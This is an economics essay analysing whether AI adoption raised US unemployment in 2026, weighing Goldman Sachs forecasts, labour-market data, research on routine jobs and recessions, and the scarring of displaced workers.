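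Even if a quarter of the 830,000 people had given up looking for work, counting them would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate. Hidden unemployment is therefore unlikely to explain most of Goldman's error.

### Was the warning wrong?

Mei had warned that unemployment could reach 4.8% if companies adopted AI faster than Goldman assumed. The Census Bureau's survey found that more businesses were using AI in 2026 than had expected to six months earlier, yet unemployment fell and claims for unemployment insurance reached record lows. Goldman acknowledged in its outlook for 2027 that the layoff rate had "remained historically low", although it still expects larger job losses from AI later. The published accounts don't give the rate of adoption Mei assumed, so it is hard to be sure that actual adoption was faster.

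The opposite view is that AI's effect is too small to see in the unemployment rate. If Elsie Peng was right that AI had added 0.1 points, unemployment in November would have been 3.9% without AI instead of 4.0%. The November figure can't confirm or rule out a difference that small. The Bureau gives a margin of error of about 0.3 points for a monthly change when unemployment is around 6%, and the margin is only a little smaller at today's rate.

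The payroll figures have the same problem. Forecasters missed November's job growth by 96,000 with only a month to go, six times Peng's estimate of monthly losses from AI. *Job Growth Was Overstated in 2025, but 2026 Has Strong Start* (2026) reported that the Bureau's annual revision lowered job growth for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. That correction, about 34,000 jobs a month, is twice Peng's estimate. The totals also include jobs that AI adds, such as those building data centres, which partly offset the losses.

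For the same reasons, a rise in unemployment to 4.5% would not have done much to confirm Goldman's AI estimate. A new round of tariffs or a fall in consumer spending could have caused the whole increase. Goldman's forecast for the total rate was wrong, but that is weak evidence about the small part it attributed to AI.

The result is stronger evidence against Mei's worse case. If faster AI adoption had added 0.3 points, unemployment would have been heading for 3.7% without it. Because layoffs were low, nearly all of that increase would also have had to come from weaker hiring. This is possible, but it would have required a remarkably strong economy, and neither wages nor payrolls suggested one.

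Much larger effects would show up in the unemployment rate. If AI had put even 2% of the labour force out of work, about 3.4 million more people would be unemployed, far beyond any survey error. Even with low break-even growth, the rate would have risen clearly unless millions of those people had stopped looking for work. The 2026 figures therefore show that mass unemployment has not begun, though AI may be affecting a smaller number of jobs.

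### Where a modest effect would show up

People who say the unemployment rate can't detect AI's effect should be able to name a measure that could, because otherwise no result would count against their view.

The hiring rate is a better measure of AI's effect, since most of the evidence for one concerns people whom employers didn't hire. It was still only 3.4% in October. But the job openings rate has recovered from a low of 4.0% in December 2025 to 4.6% in October, according to *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026). Finance and professional services, which are among the industries most exposed to AI, led the increase.

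If AI were rapidly taking over work in those industries, employers would have little reason to advertise more jobs. By October, professional and business services had also added 269,000 jobs since a low point a year earlier. But that category includes security guards and rubbish collectors as well as lawyers and software consultants, so it could grow while employment in the occupations most exposed to AI shrank. Job openings, like job postings, are also an imperfect guide to hiring. The most useful data would be hires by occupation and age, which the Bureau's monthly survey of job openings doesn't collect.

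Employment and participation rates by age can help distinguish people who retired from people who gave up looking for work. Berger reported that 80.7% of people aged 25 to 54 had a job in November, the same as in October. Because hardly anyone in that age group has retired, this share is much less sensitive to ageing than the overall participation rate, and it falls when people give up looking. A graduate who can't find work in accounting and goes back to university is not counted as unemployed but still lowers the share of young people with jobs.

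The unemployment rate for people aged 20 to 24 rose from 7.1% in June to 7.5% in October, while the national rate fell slightly. The youth rate was 8.0% in September, so much of its movement is probably noise. The rate for people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree fell from 2.7% to 2.6%, which gives no sign of trouble among established office workers.

The time people spend unemployed shows how hard it is to find another job. In October, unemployed people had been looking for work for an average of 27.1 weeks, up from 25.5 in June. Lichtenberg reported that 28% of unemployed people in November had been out of work for 27 weeks or more.

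The share of unemployed people who have been out of work for more than six months can rise simply because layoffs fall. Suppose 100 people are unemployed, 25 of them for more than six months. If fewer people lose their jobs and the number of recently unemployed falls from 75 to 60, the long-term share rises from 25% to 29%, even though no one is searching for longer. Something like this may have happened in 2026, since the number of long-term unemployed hardly changed between June and November. A better measure is the share of unemployed people who find a job each month, broken down by previous occupation. If that share fell steadily for former programmers and claims clerks relative to former electricians and nurses, AI would be a plausible explanation, even with national unemployment at 4%.

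## Do AI job losses wait for a recession?

Goldman's economists think AI layoffs were rare in 2026 partly because the economy was growing. In their view, companies tend to put off replacing people with technology while business is good, and do much of it during recessions.

The bank was already making this argument in October 2025, when David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei described "jobless growth", in which output rises at a healthy rate but employers add few jobs. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Goldman economists on the Gen Z hiring nightmare* that they expected most future growth to come from higher productivity, helped by AI, and little from a larger labour force. Outside health care, employers were cutting more jobs than they added. Mericle and Mei doubted that AI would cause very high unemployment, but warned that its full effects "might not become apparent until a recession hits".

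Joseph Briggs reached the same conclusion a year later, in the note of 22 October 2026 that forecast the displacement of up to 9% of workers. Goldman published its outlook for 2027 on 15 November. The bank expects low hiring and few layoffs to last one more year before AI displacement starts to have a larger effect, Lichtenberg reported. It also expects the economy to grow by 2.4% in 2027, without a recession.

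The outlook ties the larger losses to a date rather than a downturn, which suggests another reason for the delay, that companies need time to adopt AI. Both reasons could be true, but if slow adoption is the main one, large losses could come in 2028 while the economy is still growing.

### Why companies might wait

Suppose a bank has 100 clerks who each process ten loan applications a day. New software raises that to 12.5, so 80 clerks could do the work. While lending is growing, the bank has good reasons to keep all 100. It may soon need them, and reorganising the department would slow it down at its busiest time. Layoffs also cost severance pay and prompt other employees to look for jobs elsewhere.

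Then a recession reduces applications by 10%, and the bank cuts its staff to the number it needs:

| | Applications a day | Clerks, without the software | Clerks, with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the recession | 1,000 | 100 | 100 (80 needed) |
| During the recession | 900 | 90 | 72 |
| After the recovery | 1,000 | 100 | 80 |

With the software, the bank lays off 28 clerks instead of ten and later rehires only eight. The number of clerks falls suddenly and stays lower, although the software arrived years earlier.

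Mericle and Mei gave a similar explanation. Companies use recessions to lay off people in their less productive areas, especially after hiring too many people during a productivity boom. A recession also lets managers blame the economy for layoffs they had put off to avoid being the bad guy, as in Richard Hanania's list.

But until the recession comes, the bank is paying 20 clerks it doesn't need. It can afford that only if profits are good and its competitors are keeping unneeded staff too. If companies wait for a recession to cut jobs, output per worker should rise little at first and then jump when the layoffs come. Mericle and Mei pointed to the recovery from the 2001 recession, when productivity kept growing quickly and output recovered before employment did. In early 2026, Ronnie Walker found no clear link between AI and productivity. That result fits equally well with companies keeping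 people they no longer need or with AI not saving them much work.

### What Briggs measured

Briggs looked at the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk, secretary, machine operator and mechanic. Lichtenberg reported that this share was stable during expansions but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards.

Briggs also compared industries. A 1% productivity gain from technology usually raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, and by a further 0.1 to 0.2 points when the national unemployment rate was already rising.

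If AI adds 1.5 points a year to productivity, that difference comes to 0.15 to 0.3 points of extra unemployment, or roughly 255,000 to 510,000 people. By comparison, the unemployment rate rose by about 5 points in the Great Recession of 2007–2009. Taken at face value, Briggs's estimate implies that a recession would make AI displacement moderately worse, not that employers are postponing millions of layoffs until one comes.

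The effect could be much larger if companies put off several years of automation until a recession. Briggs's ratio relates the rise in unemployment to the size of the productivity gain, so it applies to the whole gain. If companies made three years of AI gains, or 4.5%, during a single recession, the ratio implies that AI would raise unemployment by 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points. That range includes the 2.4 points in Goldman's worst scenario from January, which assumed faster adoption and more displacement than in the past.

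Briggs found that employment in the 25 occupations hit hardest by earlier technologies fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. Total employment falls by only about 1% per point if the labour force is steady, so these occupations were much more sensitive than average. An occupation with 100,000 workers that would have shrunk to 75,000 anyway would end up with about 63,000 if unemployment rose by three points.

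Some of that sensitivity may have nothing to do with technology. Zhao's list includes dockworkers and shipping clerks, who lose work in any recession because there are fewer goods to move. A better test of automation would compare proofreaders, who are also on the list, with similar workers whose jobs technology had hardly changed.

Goldman recommends watching AI-attributed layoffs for early signs of displacement, because most of the 25 occupations shrank mainly through departures and hiring plans may react too slowly. There were few such layoffs in October 2026, when Sarah Dong counted about 1,200, according to Wilkins, but a layoff count doesn't capture a fall in hiring.

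### Routine jobs and jobless recoveries

The academic research behind Goldman's argument began as an attempt to explain why US employment has recovered more slowly from recessions since 1990. In the two years after a recession ended, employment grew by a little over 5% before 1990 but by just under 1% since then, according to figures cited in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (Graetz and Michaels, 2016). The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu proposed that employment now recovers slowly because recessions permanently destroy many routine jobs, and the people who held them need time to move into other kinds of work.

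Hershbein and Kahn's *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* found support for this in job advertisements. It compared US metropolitan areas that the Great Recession hit hard with those it hit less hard. Employers in the hard-hit areas raised their skill requirements more, and the difference lasted until at least the end of 2015. Areas and companies that raised their requirements also tended to invest more in equipment. The change was greatest in routine office occupations, which are more like AI-exposed jobs than factory work is.

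This is probably the best evidence for Goldman's view, because it compares many areas within one recession rather than a handful of recessions. Employers can be choosier when many people need work, but that effect should have faded as unemployment fell, and it wouldn't explain the investment. The Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?* also reports Hershbein and Kahn's point that many people's skills can lose value all at once. With a gradual change, fewer people would need retraining in any one year.

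Graetz and Michaels tested whether the theory holds outside the United States. Other rich countries also lost middle-skill routine jobs to technology, so if the theory is right, they should have had jobless recoveries too. The economists used data on 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011 to measure how employment changed during each recession and in the following two years. They also checked whether industries with more routine work did worse after 1985, when companies were adopting computers quickly.

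Jaimovich and Siu's account broadly fitted the American data but not the data for the countries as a whole. Across the countries, output recovered more slowly after 1985 than before, but employment recovered about as fast. Routine-intensive industries had deeper recessions than other industries, but the gap existed before 1985 and did not widen afterwards. These industries also did not recover more slowly in the countries where their long-run decline had been greatest.

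Graetz and Michaels found one partial exception. In industries where computers and communications equipment made up a larger share of capital, employment grew more slowly in the first year of recent recoveries, but not in the second.

The American pattern may therefore have causes specific to the United States. Graetz and Michaels mention longer unemployment benefits and the decline of unions as possible explanations. Goldman could still be right about American workers if weak unions make it easier for employers to replace people in a downturn. But its argument would be a poor guide to how AI will affect employment in Germany or France.

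It is also possible that routine jobs disappear in recessions largely because most kinds of jobs do. Foote and Ryan, in *Labor-Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle*, found that American recessions hurt workers at all skill levels at about the same time, including highly skilled workers whom long-run trends favoured. Many routine jobs are in factories, which cut production in any downturn. This can explain why routine jobs fall suddenly in a recession, but not why they failed to return.

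### Layoffs or missing hires

Earlier research conflicts with Briggs's account of how routine jobs disappear. In *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014) tracked people as they moved between routine jobs, other jobs, unemployment and being out of the labour force. The decline came mainly from fewer people entering routine jobs, and changes among young people mattered most. Changes in how often people quit or lost routine jobs explained very little of the decline, according to an article on their research on the economics site VoxEU.

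The bank example shows how recessions could still matter. Clerks have always lost their jobs in recessions, but the bank used to rehire them. If it stops rehiring them, employment falls permanently, even when layoffs are no higher than in earlier recessions. This fits another result in the VoxEU article, that unemployed people who had held routine jobs became less likely to find another one.

Briggs also studied occupations that lost more than half of their jobs in five years, such as photo processing. Normal turnover may not shrink an occupation that quickly, so employers may have to lay people off. Slower hiring may be enough when an occupation declines gradually.

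If jobs exposed to AI decline the way Cortes and colleagues found routine jobs did, the effects could appear without layoffs. Weak hiring of young people in exposed jobs may already be one of those effects, though interest rates and other causes could explain some of it. A recession would then make an existing problem worse.

The decline of routine jobs is also an imperfect measure of automation, because these jobs disappear for other reasons too, such as factories closing when companies move production abroad. *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, by Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu, uses an economic model to estimate that automation alone explained a relatively small part of the combined fall in routine employment and rise in low-wage manual work and joblessness.

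### How AI could be different

Briggs's chart contains only four drops, and the recessions behind them had different causes. The 2001 recession followed the collapse of internet shares, the one in 2008 followed a housing crash, and in 2020 a pandemic closed shops and offices. Lichtenberg doesn't list the 1990–91 recession among the drops, although Jaimovich and Siu consider it the first with a jobless recovery. Briggs gets more data by studying many industries and occupations, but they all went through the same few recessions.

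AI also affects different employers than factory automation did. In a recession, a factory gets fewer orders and its machine operators have less work, but a law firm may get more work from bankruptcies. Jobs in finance, software and professional services may therefore respond to a recession less predictably than factory jobs did.

AI also costs less upfront than industrial robots, which require a large investment that is hard to finance when sales are falling. A company can subscribe to an AI service within days and cancel it later, so it could replace people faster in the next recession than it could with robots. But low upfront costs also give the company less reason to wait for a recession, because it can try AI in one team without disrupting the rest. It is hard to say which effect will be larger.

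The next recession could even start with AI, as the 2001 recession started with the internet boom. In October, Goldman thought hiring for AI-related construction was offsetting most of the job shortfall in exposed industries, Zhao reported. If companies suddenly stopped building data centres, those construction jobs would disappear just as other employers were looking for ways to cut costs.

Any increase in layoffs would also do more damage than usual because hiring is so low, as Goldman Sachs economists warned in November 2025. If layoffs rose by a quarter from September's 1.6 million, another 400,000 people a month would lose their jobs. If they took three months to find work, unemployment would rise by 1.2 million people, adding 0.7 percentage points to the unemployment rate, and if they took five months, it would rise by 2 million, adding 1.2 points.

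### What would count against Goldman's explanation

The low layoffs of 2026 don't help decide whether Goldman is right, because its economists would expect them in a growing economy and sceptics would expect them if AI can't replace many people. If the bank treats every year without layoffs as a postponement, its forecast can't be proved wrong during an expansion.

In Goldman's favour, Mericle and Mei made the argument before anyone needed to explain why a wave of layoffs hadn't come. But Mei warned in February that AI could add up to 0.3 percentage points more to unemployment in 2026 if companies adopted it faster, and that estimate did not depend on a recession. The bank has put more weight on the business cycle since then.

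The outlook for 2027 makes the claim about slow adoption easier to test. If many more companies are using AI by the end of 2029, and employment in the most exposed occupations has still kept up with employment in other occupations, slow adoption will be a poor explanation for the lack of job losses. If there has been no recession by then, companies could still be waiting for one before they cut jobs.

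A recession would test that belief. If Briggs's historical estimate applies to AI, a three-point rise in unemployment should reduce employment in the hardest-hit occupations by an additional 12% or so over five years. Economists would have to compare these occupations with others that recessions normally hit about as hard. Goldman's explanation would be wrong if the exposed jobs did no worse, or if they returned when output recovered. It would also be wrong if AI displaced millions of people while the economy was healthy, although people who expect mass unemployment would then be right.

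Researchers can study this without a national recession, because some cities and industries are always doing badly. Using the same approach as Hershbein and Kahn, they could check whether companies with falling sales replace more people with AI than growing companies that use the same tools. Struggling companies cut jobs even without AI, and may blame AI for the cuts, so researchers would also need to check whether these companies rehire when sales recover. If they do, AI probably hadn't replaced those workers.

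### What happens to people who lose their jobs

People who lose their jobs to technology can suffer for years, even if the unemployment rate rises only briefly. Economists call this scarring. Mei and Jessica Rindels studied it using surveys that followed more than 20,000 Americans, one group born in the 1950s and 1960s and another in the 1980s. For each decade since 1980, they identified the occupations in which technology had reduced employment most, then looked at what happened to people who lost jobs in them.

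*Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that workers displaced by technology took about a month longer to find a job than other displaced workers, and their pay fell by over 3% more when they did. Over ten years, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never been displaced and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers, so about half of the shortfall came from losing a job to technology rather than for another reason.

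For example, someone earning $60,000 who kept their job and got a real increase of 20% over the decade would end up earning $72,000. Someone who lost their job to technology would earn about $66,000, and someone who lost it for another reason would earn about $69,000.

Mei and Rindels attributed the larger losses mainly to people moving into more routine work that needed fewer analytical and social skills. The technology that eliminated their jobs had also made their skills less valuable to other employers. People who lost their jobs between ages 25 and 35 also built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later. They were also less likely to be married at a given age.

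Among workers displaced by technology, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in earnings as the others. They changed occupations more easily and often moved into more analytical work. Workers who took vocational or technical courses within three years of losing their jobs had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the decade and were 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again. Some of this difference may be because people with better prospects were more likely to take a course.

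In October 2026 Mei published the first results for people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025. They also took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to look 'long-lasting'*). Getting back to full-time work took about five weeks longer for people aged 35 and over and three weeks longer for younger people. The new jobs were often exposed to AI too, so some people could lose their jobs to it again.

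The data came from a government survey that asks people every two years about jobs they lost in the previous three years. It took place in January 2026, so people who lost a job in 2025 had at most about a year to find another. The estimate for unemployment after a year must therefore depend heavily on people who lost their jobs early in 2025. The data would also include people who lost AI-exposed jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a programmer whose employer went bankrupt.

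Older people have more trouble finding work after any kind of layoff. In a wider group of displaced workers who had held their jobs for at least three years, nearly 73% of those aged 25 to 54 had found work by January 2026, compared with about 57% of those aged 55 to 64. Among displaced workers of all ages who went from one full-time job to another, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62% in the previous survey.

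Mei found the results for younger workers encouraging, given fears that AI would hurt recent graduates most. But the survey covers only people who had a job, so it leaves out graduates who never get a first job.

The people in Mei's October study lost their jobs while the economy was growing. Lichtenberg reported that, in the historical data, workers displaced by technology took longer to find a job than other displaced workers, and a recession widened that gap by about three weeks. It also widened the gaps in the risk of becoming unemployed again and the risk of leaving the labour force by 5 percentage points each. If the same happened with AI, people who lost their jobs to it during a recession would take about seven weeks longer than other displaced workers to find a new one, at a time when everyone's search was taking longer.
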